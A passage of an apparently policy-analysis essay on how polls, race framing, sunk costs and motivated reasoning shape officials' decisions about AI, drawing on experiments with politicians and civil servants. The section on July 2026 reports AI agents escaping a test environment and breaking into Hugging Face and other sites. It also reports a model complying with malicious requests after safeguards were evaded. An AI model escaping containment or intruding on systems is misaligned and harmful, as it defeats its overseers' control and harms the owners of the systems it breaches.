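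| *Poll*, spring 2026, Trump voters | Safe and well-regulated AI, even if China develops it faster, or the fastest development to beat China, even with fewer safeguards | 54% of non-MAGA voters for safety; MAGA voters split 42% to 42% |
| Goddard, September 2026 | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity | Split |

Support for safety is highest in the poll that leaves China out. This looks like a framing effect, but the pollsters questioned different people at different times, so the differences could have other causes. America's New Majority Project came closer to testing this in 2024 by asking the same people twice. After it raised the prospect of China becoming the world leader in AI, the share who wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%, while 50% still wanted limits. But some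 respondents may have guessed which answer the pollster expected, and no control group answered twice without the question about China.

Poll sponsors also have interests. Jones (2026) reports in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* that AI guardrails were more popular than leading China in technology in a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of musicians, writers and other creative workers who fear that AI threatens their jobs. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach, and that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute says in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that it also tested whether these preferences held when the wording changed. This makes its results more credible than those from a single question,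 though the institute chose which wordings to test.

The questions about China also assume that stricter rules or slower development could make the United States lose its lead, and many supporters of regulation dispute this. For example, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, an article on the New York State Senate's website, argues that China has far more national regulation of AI than the United States does and is catching up anyway. Respondents also often disagree that the United States is ahead, as the questions assume. In a June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 36% of American adults thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third were not sure. A question about ceding the lead makes little sense to someone who thinks China is already ahead.

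In a September survey by CBS News and YouGov that did not force a choice between the two, most Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped, and most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China does, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). These answers are consistent if people expect both countries to slow down, or think America can slow down a little and stay ahead.

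### The argument for treating AI as a race

In May 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published a detailed argument for staying ahead of China in AI. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the governments of the countries where companies build the most capable AI will shape how the world uses it. The Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech, repress minorities and hack foreign organisations. Authoritarian rulers have always needed large numbers of people for surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could remove that need.

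Anthropic also argues that a government with control of a new military capability could start using it within weeks. Its example is its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the vulnerabilities.

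A third part of the argument is that safety suffers when two countries are nearly level, because companies feel pressure to release models without careful testing and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports, which it thinks could help secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also thinks talks with China on safety are more likely to succeed from a position of strength.

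It argues that Chinese laboratories take less care, citing a finding that only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations. It also cites a US government test in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests that used a common technique for evading safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

On this view, an official who cares about safety should want a large American lead. Anthropic uses the word "race" but warns that it can mislead by suggesting a finish line after which one side has won for good. Anthropic expects a continuing struggle for advantage instead.

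The link between a lead and safety is the most doubtful step. A large lead over China would give American companies time for testing, but they would still compete with one another and might use the time to build more powerful models. The argument also offers little reassurance about accidents that American systems cause while the United States is ahead. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in export controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors. This is a reason to check its evidence, though the DeepSeek result comes from a government body rather than from the company.

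### The argument against, and who promotes the race

Transformer, a publication about AI, argues that the American picture of China is wrong. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, emphasizes spreading AI applications through the economy and doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most mental work. China's latest five-year plan mentions AGI only in cautious terms. The government has made no concerted attempt to centralize control of the country's computing power, which a state-led effort to build AGI would require. Chinese companies also raise much less money than American ones. Zhipu AI has raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

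These facts are evidence against the idea that Beijing is sprinting towards AGI. They are weaker evidence against Anthropic's argument, which depends on what the Party could do with very capable AI rather than on whether it aims for AGI. Transformer also acknowledges that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI.

It also argues that talk of a race can start a real one by destroying the trust that an agreement would need. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan opened with a line about a race for global dominance, and a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said that the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is one person's account, but it describes an effect in China, which a survey of American officials would miss.

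Companies have promoted the race frame when they wanted contracts or less regulation. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the military contractor Scale AI, told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America must win the AI war. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned that a California bill on safety testing would let China take the lead. Meta funded a group that ran advertisements about the AI race with China. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan and used the rivalry to support every policy it proposed, including weaker copyright restrictions on training data.

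None of this shows that the danger from China is invented, since a company can profit from a true statement. But it helps explain why officials hear about the race so often. Transformer also has an interest, which it discloses. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. Transformer reports that the foundation also funded two research organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's efforts to keep advanced chips from China.

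People who favour safety rules also choose their words strategically, so officials hear carefully chosen messages from both sides. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women and recorded their reactions from moment to moment. It recommended starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moving on to an AI system that had escaped its test environment, and ending with catastrophe (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026).

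Describing AI as a race also doesn't commit an official to any one policy. In Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026), Republican members of Congress cite the race to support waiving environmental rules for mineral refineries and burning more coal to power data centres. Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat, cites it to criticise the administration for letting China buy certain AI chips. Some in the industry argue that America wins by selling its technology widely. If an experiment found that the word "race" made officials care more about AI, it still wouldn't show whether they would export more chips or fewer.

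Samm Sacks, a China specialist, made a more specific claim that would be easier to test, telling Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". A researcher could give legislators the same bill with and without a sentence saying it would help the United States compete with China. If the sentence increased support for bills that plainly have nothing to do with China, it would be hard to argue that legislators had learned anything relevant from it.

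### Washington after the break-ins of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an online community for open-source AI (Pointer 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). In recent months, agents from major technology companies have breached the websites of businesses, research institutions and government agencies. A safety frame stresses events like these. Members of Congress from both parties responded with proposals amid worries that developers were losing control of their models (LaCasse 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Pointer thought none of the proposals was likely to advance soon, because Congress was in recess before the midterm elections.

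Trump refused to slow AI development because, he said, China would gain an advantage. On 25 September the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. Four days later, major AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that calls for internal and external reviews of their work.

Emphasis framing most simply predicts that officials give more weight to whichever danger is prominent at the time. The break-ins made harm from AI systems more prominent, so support for safety measures should have risen, and the proposals in Congress and the accord fit that prediction. Trump's refusal fits the race frame. But, as with reference points, these explanations are of little use unless an analyst can predict which frame each official will adopt.

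Trump's actions before July suggest that the description of the break-ins had little to do with his refusal. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and his administration's Action Plan called for fewer regulatory barriers a year before the break-ins. Years of talk about a race may have helped form that position, but the experiments offer little evidence of how, because they measure the response to a single message rather than the effect of hearing it hundreds of times.

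Framing also doesn't explain the form the response took. The choice of a voluntary accord over binding rules could reflect the companies' influence, the recess in Congress or a general dislike of regulation. The dialogue with Beijing counts against the view that the race frame makes cooperation impossible, although Anthropic wants both a lead and talks. The dialogue may also have had other causes. According to press reports that Transformer cites, the two governments had been considering official discussions on AI for some time before announcing them.

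Even the break-ins can fit either frame. An official worried about safety would see that a leading company had lost control of its agents. An official worried about China would also notice how well the agents could hack, and might want to make sure no Chinese laboratory got more capable ones first. A fuller account of the incident could push the two officials further apart even if neither made a logical error.

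Trump also did not simply follow the general public. In a late September poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 67% disapproved of his handling of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). His own supporters are more divided, and he may have paid more attention to them. He may also believe that losing the lead to China would be worse than anything the agents did in July. That belief could be wrong without being a framing error. Evidence of a framing error would have to show that he would have accepted the same slowdown, on the same facts, if an adviser had described it differently.

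## Sunk investments and national AI programmes

Governments that decide to compete in AI pay for computers, chips and research, and later have to decide whether to continue. By then some of the money is a sunk cost, meaning money or effort that no present choice can recover. Suppose a government has spent £400 million on a computing centre that needs another £200 million to finish and will then be worth £150 million to the country. The government should stop, because finishing would lose a further £50 million and the £400 million is gone either way.

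If ministers finished the centre because they had already spent £400 million on it, that would be escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already gone in. The idea comes from an experiment Staw published in 1976, which *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) re-examined.

Escalation is hard to identify because it depends on why officials continue a project. If the centre needed only £100 million more, ministers would be right to finish it, even though the project as a whole would still lose £350 million. Past spending usually brings a project closer to completion, so large sunk costs and good reasons to continue tend to occur together.

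Officials may also continue a programme simply because it is the existing policy. Feldman and Wong argue in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment* that escalation requires sunk costs, bad news about progress, and a choice between putting in more and pulling back. Reluctance to change the status quo requires neither sunk costs nor bad news, so an official can resist changing a rule that has cost nothing and works tolerably well.

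### A loan programme that fell short

In 2015 Sheffer and colleagues asked 382 members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and 4,415 citizens of the same countries, to vote on a small business loan programme. In the scenario, the government had invested $500 million five years earlier and expected to get it all back. The programme was about to end, and the return was $50 million short in one version and $200 million short in the other. The department running it wanted one more year and another $100 million to help businesses that were struggling to repay. Its officials projected that this would recover both the shortfall and the new $100 million.

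Overall, 84% of the politicians voted for the extension, compared with 71% of citizens. Politicians were also more likely to vote for it in Belgium (85% against 69%), Canada (75% against 60%) and Israel (90% against 84%). Sheffer and colleagues conclude that politicians are more prone than other people to escalate commitment when facing sunk costs. Two of the researchers later applied the result to Washington, suggesting in Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* that elected officials may be less likely than other people to back away from a course in which they have invested time and resources.

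The 13-point gap between politicians and citizens does not isolate the effect of past spending, however, because nobody in either group voted on the same $100 million proposal without money already in the programme. Politicians may have favoured the extension more because they trust government departments more, like to be seen helping small businesses or are used to renewing programmes. Ideology explains little of the gap. Politicians who opposed government intervention in the economy were somewhat less likely to vote for the extension than those who supported it (81% against 87%), but both shares were well above the citizens' 71%.

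The researchers randomly varied the size of the shortfall. If past losses made politicians keep paying, the larger shortfall should have raised support. According to *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, 81% of the politicians who read about a $200 million shortfall voted for the extension, compared with 86% of those who read about a $50 million one. The difference is not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with the larger shortfall doing anything from cutting the odds of a yes vote by about 60% to raising them by about 17%. Among citizens, 70% voted for the extension after reading about the larger shortfall and 72% after reading about the smaller one.

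The shortfall is also an odd measure of sunk cost. In both versions, the government had invested $500 million, and the department said the extension would recover all of it. Money that can still be recovered is not sunk, so a politician who believed the projection had a good reason to vote yes.

How much a politician had to trust the department's projection depends on the version. The calculation below uses the vignette's numbers, but Sheffer and colleagues did not carry it out. It assumes that a successful extension returns everything the department projected and a failed one returns nothing. The extra $100 million is then worth spending if the chance of success multiplied by the return is more than $100 million. The last column shows when someone who takes risks to avoid losses would vote yes, using the square-root formula for prospect theory with full repayment as the reference point.

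| Money still outstanding | Return if the extension succeeds | Chance of success needed to break even | Chance at which the formula predicts a yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $150 million | 67% | 42% |
| $200 million | $300 million | 33% | 18% |

The larger loss is the better prospect because the same $100 million can recover more. If a failed extension still returned half of the new money, the break-even chances would fall to 50% and 20%. A politician who valued the jobs the loans created could accept even lower chances.

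Sunk-cost bias and a sound calculation both predict more support for the extension after the larger loss, but support was not higher. Politicians may have trusted the department less after it lost 40% of its money than after it lost 10%. Someone who thought the extension had a 70% chance of success after the small loss and a 30% chance after the large one would be right to vote for it in the first case and against it in the second.

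Detecting a bias would have required asking the politicians how likely they thought the extension was to work. A politician who put the chance at 25%, with $200 million outstanding, and still voted yes would be making a bet that loses on average. She would also fit the pattern in the Asian Disease problem, where politicians gambled to avoid losses.

Some politicians read that an election was a month away and that reporters were asking how they would vote. Of these, 81% supported the extension, compared with 86% of the others, a difference that could again be due to chance. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that politicians extend failing programmes to hide the failure from voters.

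### Keeping the plan already in place

Sheffer and colleagues tested attachment to the status quo more directly. They gave politicians and citizens a choice between two economic plans, one with 3% growth and a 3% budget deficit, the other with 5% growth and a 5% deficit. They randomly chose which plan to present as the existing one. 67% of politicians and 64% of citizens chose to keep the existing plan, whichever it was.

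Of the politicians who read that the 3% plan was already in place, 69% chose it. Of those who read that the 5% plan was in place, 66% chose the 5% plan and 34% chose the 3% plan. Calling the 3% plan the existing policy therefore raised its support by 35 points. Among citizens, it raised support from 40% to 68%, or 28 points. The seven-point gap between politicians and citizens could be due to chance, but the effect on politicians is large and clear.

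Outside an experiment, keeping an existing policy can be sensible, because officials know it works at least passably and changing it costs money. Those reasons would easily justify a small advantage for the existing plan, but a 35-point advantage is harder to defend when the alternative comes with its own growth and deficit figures.

This result may explain part of the vote on the loan programme, since an extension continues something familiar. The two biases would also affect AI programmes differently. If sunk costs are the problem, officials would find a programme harder to stop as they spend more on it. If the problem is attachment to the status quo, the programme would be hard to stop as soon as officials regard it as established, even if they have spent little on it. The same attachment would make it hard to start a new programme or introduce the first rules on AI.

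### Civil servants and a doubtful aid project

Researchers have varied past spending more directly in experiments on civil servants. *From Biased Bureaucrats to Mindful Mandarins* (Dercon, 2016) reports a survey of 1,147 staff at the Department for International Development, which then ran British overseas aid and employed Dercon as chief economist. The staff imagined managing a five-year, £500 million programme to conserve a small country's forests. In the scenario, a new provincial government announced plans after four years for a hydropower dam that would require major resettlement and make the programme's returns more uncertain, but it still wanted the programme finished.

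Each person surveyed was told that the programme had spent 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its money, with the share chosen at random, and was asked how likely they were to commit the rest. People who were told a higher share were more willing to continue. Dercon calls this a sunk cost bias, arguing that the share already spent should make no difference.

But that share also determines how much more the government has to pay. At 30% the programme needs another £350 million, and at 90% it needs only £50 million. If the benefits come mainly on completion, which would be worth £200 million, an official should stop at 30% or 50% and finish at 70% or 90%. An unbiased official would therefore show the same pattern that Dercon found. His reasoning holds only if each remaining pound buys about the same benefit however much has already been spent. That may be partly true of forest conservation, where protecting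 half the land is worth something, but it is less true of a computer.

A programme that has spent only 30% of its budget after four of its five years is also far behind schedule, and officials may well doubt that it could spend the remaining £350 million properly in the last year.

The World Bank tested its own staff with a similar scenario, in which policy changes made a $500 million project unlikely to achieve any results. Staff who believed this had no good reason to pay for completion, whether it cost $50 million or $350 million. In the scenario the British staff read, however, the provincial government's plans made success less certain but still possible, so a lower cost of finishing could be a good reason to continue. *Biased Policy Professionals*, an academic paper on the experiments at the two organisations, concludes that both sets of staff showed sunk cost bias. A cleaner test would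 keep the cost of finishing at £100 million for everyone and vary only whether the government had already spent £100 million or £900 million.

Dercon's other results are less open to this objection. Staff thought their colleagues were more likely than themselves to commit the remaining money, which suggests they saw the department as a place where people keep spending. When choosing between gambles, they were also more cautious with the department's money than with their own. An official this cautious may keep funding a doubtful project because stopping it looks like the risky choice for her. Dercon says officials put off stopping projects because they see stopping early as failure.

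### Military and civilian leaders in a losing war game

In experiments about hypothetical projects, participants have no money at stake. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* describes the evidence from people's actual behaviour as limited and inconsistent, though surveys have documented the sunk cost effect well. Jonathan Renshon used real money in *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015). His participants were 77 people on a Harvard course for senior officials, mostly high-ranking American civil servants and military officers, and 64 adults from the Boston area, matched to them as closely as possible.

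Renshon randomly assigned participants to write about a time they might lose status in their colleagues' eyes, a time they might gain it, or an ordinary working day. Participants then played a game in which they held half of an island and had 100 units of soldiers, together worth $10. On each turn they could stop and keep the money they had left, or send up to 15 units to capture more land. Anyone who captured the whole island would win $200. Renshon designed the game so that players were worse off after every turn, and nobody won.

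Participants who had written about losing status spent more on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Renshon found a clearer pattern when he accounted for power, which he measured by membership of the leaders' group, the number of people participants had managed and how powerful they felt. Among those who had written about losing status, the more powerful spent less than average and the less powerful spent more. Power made no detectable difference among participants who had written about an ordinary day.

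He concludes that power protects leaders from the effects of a threat to their status. This is plausible, but he could not randomly assign power, and powerful people differ from others in many ways. He also claims strong evidence that fear of losing status makes people throw good money after bad, but that evidence depends on dividing a fairly small sample into subgroups. Because he did not vary how much players had already spent, the game tests the effect of status on persistence, not the effect of sunk costs.

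Persisting for a turn or two was also a reasonable gamble for players who did not know the odds. Sending 15 units cost $1.50, so a 0.75% chance of winning $200 would be enough to justify it. Persisting became harder to defend as players kept losing ground.

If the result holds for governments, officials who fear their country is losing its place in AI should persist longest with failing programmes when they also feel weak. Renshon makes a similar point about leaders who believe their state is in decline. American officials who worry about China but feel their country is stronger might be less affected. However, Renshon tested threats to people's personal standing at work, and he acknowledges that a threat to a country's standing may affect its leaders less.

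### Who would be embarrassed by stopping

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) attributes the sunk cost effect to people's desire not to appear wasteful. A minister can avoid looking wasteful by finishing a useless project, because a finished building is easier to defend than a half-finished one.

*Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect* (1989) explains how concern for reputation could lead even someone who calculates carefully to keep investing in a failing project. In its model, able managers choose good projects more often, and employers pay managers according to how able they seem. If a manager privately learns that her project is bad, switching to another would reveal that she chose badly, so she may continue with it to protect her reputation, even though she knows this wastes money. If the bad news is public, continuing hides nothing and she always switches.

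Applied to government, the model predicts that ministers will persist longest when only insiders know that a programme is failing. It also predicts that their successors will find it easier to stop, because the original choice is not evidence of their own judgment.

There are reasons to doubt the second prediction. Renshon notes that Richard Nixon campaigned on cutting America's losses in Vietnam but found it very hard to stop the escalation he inherited. *Behavioral Evidence* cites recent studies suggesting that people may escalate because of others' investments. Davis and Bobko (1986), in *Contextual Effects on Escalation Processes in Public Sector Decision Making*, varied personal responsibility in a task about public spending and got mixed results. After a setback, people with little responsibility escalated with some options, and people with a lot of responsibility did so with others.

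Officials also sometimes persist because of political pressure. According to Hutchinson, Berg and Kellison (2018), in *Political activity in escalation of commitment*, elected officials in the United States often commit large sums to sports facilities despite contrary evidence and mixed support from residents. They attribute this partly to political activity, which is missing when a politician responds to a vignette alone.

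### Public programmes and private spending

Most of the money going into AI is private. Chan told Congress in April that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $650 billion this year (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026). Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, which is less than a hundredth of that.

Experiments on officials are of little help in predicting whether those four companies will stop spending, because the companies' executives and shareholders would bear most of the loss and the embarrassment. Officials become involved when they support the spending with public money or political effort. Chan recommends faster permits for the power plants and grid connections that data centres need, incentives for American companies to release open models, and large-scale computing for academic researchers. A government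 that did all this would have its own reasons to want the boom to continue, and a company's decision to stop spending could embarrass a minister who had promised voters that data centres would bring jobs.

The officials who would have to stop the Genesis Mission belong to the administration that launched it, so they have a reason to persist to protect their reputations. But persisting would count as escalation only if there had been bad news about the programme. Committed money is also not necessarily sunk, since agencies can sometimes cancel or redirect what they have promised but not yet paid. To judge whether the government is escalating, an analyst would need to know how much money it can still recover, what the programme has produced and what another billion dollars would add.

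China's drive to produce its own chips looks more like escalation, because it has grown despite serious setbacks. Chan says China set out in 2014 to lead the world in every major part of the semiconductor industry by 2030. The United States and its allies have since blocked China's access to the most advanced chipmaking machines. Chinese factories have to use older equipment, which reduces the share of usable chips and raises the cost of each one. Beijing responded by making self-sufficiency a higher priority, and its latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures".

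But the export controls that made success harder also made it more valuable, because China can no longer rely on buying the best chips abroad. In an invented example, a domestic industry before the controls might have a 50% chance of success, be worth $100 billion if it succeeded and cost a further $40 billion to build, for an expected gain of $10 billion. After the controls, it might have a 30% chance, be worth $300 billion and cost a further $60 billion, for an expected gain of $30 billion. The case for spending is stronger even though success is less likely and the cost is higher.

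There are signs of success, too. Domestic chips made up nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to Chan, whereas Nvidia held 90% or more before 2023. The shift happened partly because the controls kept the company's best chips out, so it doesn't show that the Chinese chips are as good as Nvidia's.

China also has a new $138 billion state fund to guide venture capital, and its main targets include robots and other AI in physical machines. The reputation model would predict trouble if the fund's managers could hide bad investments from their superiors, but the fund's size is not evidence of whether they do.

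### A British computer cancelled and revived

In 2023 Britain's Conservative government announced an £800 million exascale computer, one that can do a billion billion calculations a second, at the University of Edinburgh. Labour won the election in July 2024 and cancelled the project within a month, saying the Conservatives had promised it without setting the money aside. The university had already built a wing to house the computer, at a small fraction of the computer's cost. In June 2025 the Labour government promised up to £750 million for a new supercomputer at Edinburgh.

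The cancellation fits the reputation model, since the new ministers could blame their predecessors. They also had little to write off, so the cancellation is a poor test of whether they would have ignored a large sunk cost. Labour's revival of the computer is harder to explain, because the ministers who had cancelled it had the most to lose by reversing their decision. The revival shows that officials do not always stick to decisions they are responsible for.

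Perhaps ministers had more money to allocate in 2025, or had come to think that British researchers needed more computing power. The empty wing may also have influenced them. They were right to count any saving it offered over other sites, but if they chose Edinburgh to avoid the embarrassment of an unused building, they were responding to a sunk cost. Their advisers' estimates of the remaining cost at each site would help to show which reason influenced them.

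Neither government had evidence that the computer was failing, because nobody had built it. An analyst looking only for escalation would have missed the more likely mistake of cancelling a useful project and suffering from the delay. Sunk-cost experiments focus on programmes that continue too long, so they reveal little about how often officials stop too soon.

### Stopping rules

A preset stopping rule is a condition under which a programme ends or needs a fresh decision. Officials write it before the programme spends its money, when they have no losses to justify, and can base it on future costs and benefits.

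A national AI programme might have three stages of £200 million each, and be worth £800 million if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. After the first stage it needs another £400 million, so it should continue if the chance of success is above 50%. After the second it needs only £200 million, so the threshold falls to 25%. Requiring a 50% chance at every stage would end some programmes that were worth finishing. So would ending every programme that overspent by a fixed amount, since overspending is also a sunk cost.

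The value of a successful AI programme may change faster than its chance of success. A government that pays for a language model might find, two years later, that a company offers a better one for less. The rule should therefore require officials to compare finishing the programme with buying what is available at the time.

There is little direct evidence from officials that such rules work. Neither Dercon nor Renshon tested one, and Renshon notes that escalation has been surprisingly hard to correct. *Biased Policy Professionals* reports an experiment in which staff discussed decisions with one another, and suggests that this may reduce some biases. The World Bank recommends exposing officials to people who disagree with them, including "red teams" of outsiders whose job is to challenge a plan. It warns that discussion among people with similar views can make those views more extreme.

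Dercon wants organisations to stop punishing staff for unspent or wasted money, so that they can end programmes. He thinks the damage to reputations is the harder problem. An agency could reduce this problem by publishing its stopping rule and its progress, because the 1989 model predicts that managers switch when the bad news is public. But an agency that has to publish its rule might choose one it is sure to pass.

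A researcher could test whether preset stopping rules help by giving officials a programme like Dercon's, with the cost of finishing held constant. Half the officials would first write down the conditions under which they would stop the programme, and then all of them would receive the same bad news. If those who had written conditions stopped more often, that would be evidence that the rules help, provided these officials did not also stop programmes that were worth finishing.

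Governments often give a programme an end date so that legislators have to vote to renew it, which should remove the advantage of the status quo. The loan programme was about to reach such an end date, and 84% of the politicians voted to extend it.

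## Motivated reasoning about evidence on AI

A stopping rule helps only if officials read the evidence about a programme fairly. Motivated reasoning could lead them to see progress in a programme they like and failure in one they dislike. It could also lead them to explain away AI safety test results and accident reports that conflict with the policy they favour, whether that is fast development or strict rules.

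### Prior beliefs and public positions

*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes motivated reasoning as looking for, using or interpreting evidence selectively, in a way that favours a conclusion already held. Relying on earlier beliefs can look similar, but it is often sound. A civil servant who has read ten favourable audits of a hospital is right to be cautious about a single unfavourable one.

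Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, shows the difference:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if a claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a study's result would be three times as likely if private schools were better than public ones as it would be if they weren't. An official who thought there was a 20% chance that private schools are better should now think 43%, and one who thought 80% should now think 92%. They still disagree, but both have multiplied their odds by three. A motivated reader would use a higher ratio if she liked the result than if she didn't.

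Someone who sees only the officials' final opinions often can't tell which of these happened. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* makes the same point about AI agents that analyse data and recommends examining the intermediate steps.

Officials also defend positions in public that they doubt in private. A minister who tells parliament that a pilot scheme worked may know that it failed. If so, she has read the evidence correctly, and a clearer briefing would not help. An anonymous questionnaire removes much of the reason to pretend, although some people still answer factual questions to show which side they support.

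### Danish councillors and performance tables

In November 2014 Danish researchers emailed a survey to all 2,445 of the country's city councillors, and 954 (39%) answered. The councillors first said whether they preferred public or private organisations to provide public services, which Danish politicians have long argued about. Later, they read an invented table of how many people were satisfied and dissatisfied with two schools or two road maintenance suppliers, and had to say which one performed better according to the table.

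In the schools version, 84% of parents were satisfied with one school and 75% with the other. The table gave only the raw numbers, so the councillors had to work out the percentages. The researchers randomly varied which school did better and whether the table labelled them "A" and "B" or "public" and "private".

With the neutral labels, between 73% and 77% of councillors chose correctly, and their opinions about public services made no significant difference. With the public and private labels, an estimated 84% to 98% of councillors whose opinions the table supported most strongly chose correctly, depending on the version, compared with 38% to 61% of those whose opinions it contradicted most strongly. The effect of opinions was statistically significant in three of the four tests. In the fourth, where the public road supplier did better, the effect went in the same direction but could have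 been due to chance.

Prior beliefs are a poor excuse for these errors, because the question was about what the table showed and the researchers had told everyone that the figures were invented. A councillor with long experience of good public schools might sensibly give little weight to one satisfaction survey when judging real schools. Some may have answered from such experience, which would mean they misread the question rather than the numbers.

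A sample of 1,006 Danish citizens showed a similar, slightly weaker pattern, and the difference between them and the councillors was not statistically significant.

### More evidence against an opinion

The researchers expected councillors' opinions to matter less when they had more evidence. To test this, they gave all the councillors figures on two rehabilitation centres, one public and one private. Some read about one type of injury, some three and some five. For every type, about 83% of patients recovered at one centre and 75% at the other, so the extra figures all supported the same conclusion.

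Opinions mattered more to councillors' answers when the figures covered more types of injury. When the private centre did better, the gap in correct answers between the councillors whose opinions the figures supported most and those whose opinions they contradicted most grew from 28 points with one type of injury to 50 points with five. The gap grew by about as much when the public centre did better, but that increase was not statistically significant. Citizens showed no clear increase, though the difference between citizens and councillors could be due to chance.

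Most of the growth came from councillors who liked the result. The share of them who answered correctly rose from 77% to 92%, while accuracy changed little among those who disliked it. Dahlmann and Petersen's *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs* describes the findings under a headline about politicians who "double down" when they get more evidence. That is too strong, because the extra evidence failed to help councillors who disliked the result but did not clearly make them less accurate.

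Dahlmann and Petersen, two of the researchers who ran the experiments, believe that evidence changes political attitudes in the end. They point to the millions of people whom mounting evidence has persuaded about global warming, and argue that few politicians can stay credible while denying clear evidence for years. The experiment could not test this, since the councillors read all the figures in one sitting. More figures also meant more arithmetic, and overloaded readers may fall back on what they expect to be true. Governments should not assume that sending legislators longer reports on AI safety will bring them closer to agreement.

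### Politicians who had to justify their answers

Having to explain a judgment often makes members of the public more careful, so it seems that the same requirement could help politicians. Danish researchers tested this in late 2014 with 889 city councillors, and two years later with 2,109 members of the public. Participants read a table about two elderly care providers, one municipal and one private, with satisfaction rates of 83% and 75%. The researchers told a random part of each sample that they would have to write an argument for their choice that they could use in a discussion with someone who disagreed.

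| | Correct when the table most contradicted their opinions | Correct when it most supported them | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians, no justification | 57% | 92% | 35 |
| Politicians, justification required | 44% | 98% | 54 |
| Public, no justification | 32% | 83% | 51 |
| Public, justification required | 47% | 81% | 34 |

The requirement made politicians more biased. It seems to have made the public less biased, although the result for the public was only marginally significant. The difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant.

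Politicians who had to justify their answers still paid attention to the information. In a related experiment with 718 councillors in 2016, those who had to do so spent 29 seconds looking at it, compared with 24 seconds for the others. Experience also seems to matter, since the requirement increased bias among councillors who had served for at least five years but had no effect on those elected the year before. When the table supported their opinions, experienced councillors tended to cite its figures. When it didn't, they more often turned to other considerations, such as fairness or staff training. The researchers suggest that politicians learn on the job to defend a position, because voters punish inconsistency. However, they did not design the study to test this, and long-serving councillors differ from new ones in other ways.

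The result might also reflect politicians publicly defending a position rather than motivated reasoning. The researchers asked them how they would persuade an opponent, and some may have chosen the supplier they wanted to argue for while knowing that the table favoured the other one. Asking them to write down both percentages before choosing would have helped separate the two explanations. Either way, a parliamentary hearing on AI may have the same effect, because legislators there must defend their views to opponents.

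Both sets of experiments drew on the same 2,445 councillors in the same months of 2014. They are good evidence about Danish local politicians but not two independent confirmations that politicians everywhere behave this way.

### Development staff and the minimum wage

Civil servants are supposed to be impartial, and many have training in statistics. *Biased Policy Professionals*, by Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, tested whether this protects them from motivated reasoning. It surveyed 2,053 staff at the World Bank and 825 at Britain's Department for International Development. One task used the figures below, shown here in the version about a cream for skin rashes. The last column gives the answer and was not in the original.

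| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Patients did better without the cream, but it looks effective to anyone who notices only that 223 is larger than 75 or 107. Other staff saw the same numbers presented as results from a study of whether raising the minimum wage increased the incomes of the poorest 40% of people. The researchers also randomly switched the column headings, so the correct conclusion was sometimes favourable and sometimes unfavourable.

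Sixty-five percent of staff read the skin cream figures correctly, but only 45% did so when the figures were about the minimum wage. Economists were about seven percentage points more accurate than their colleagues, but their training did not significantly reduce the gap in accuracy between the two topics.

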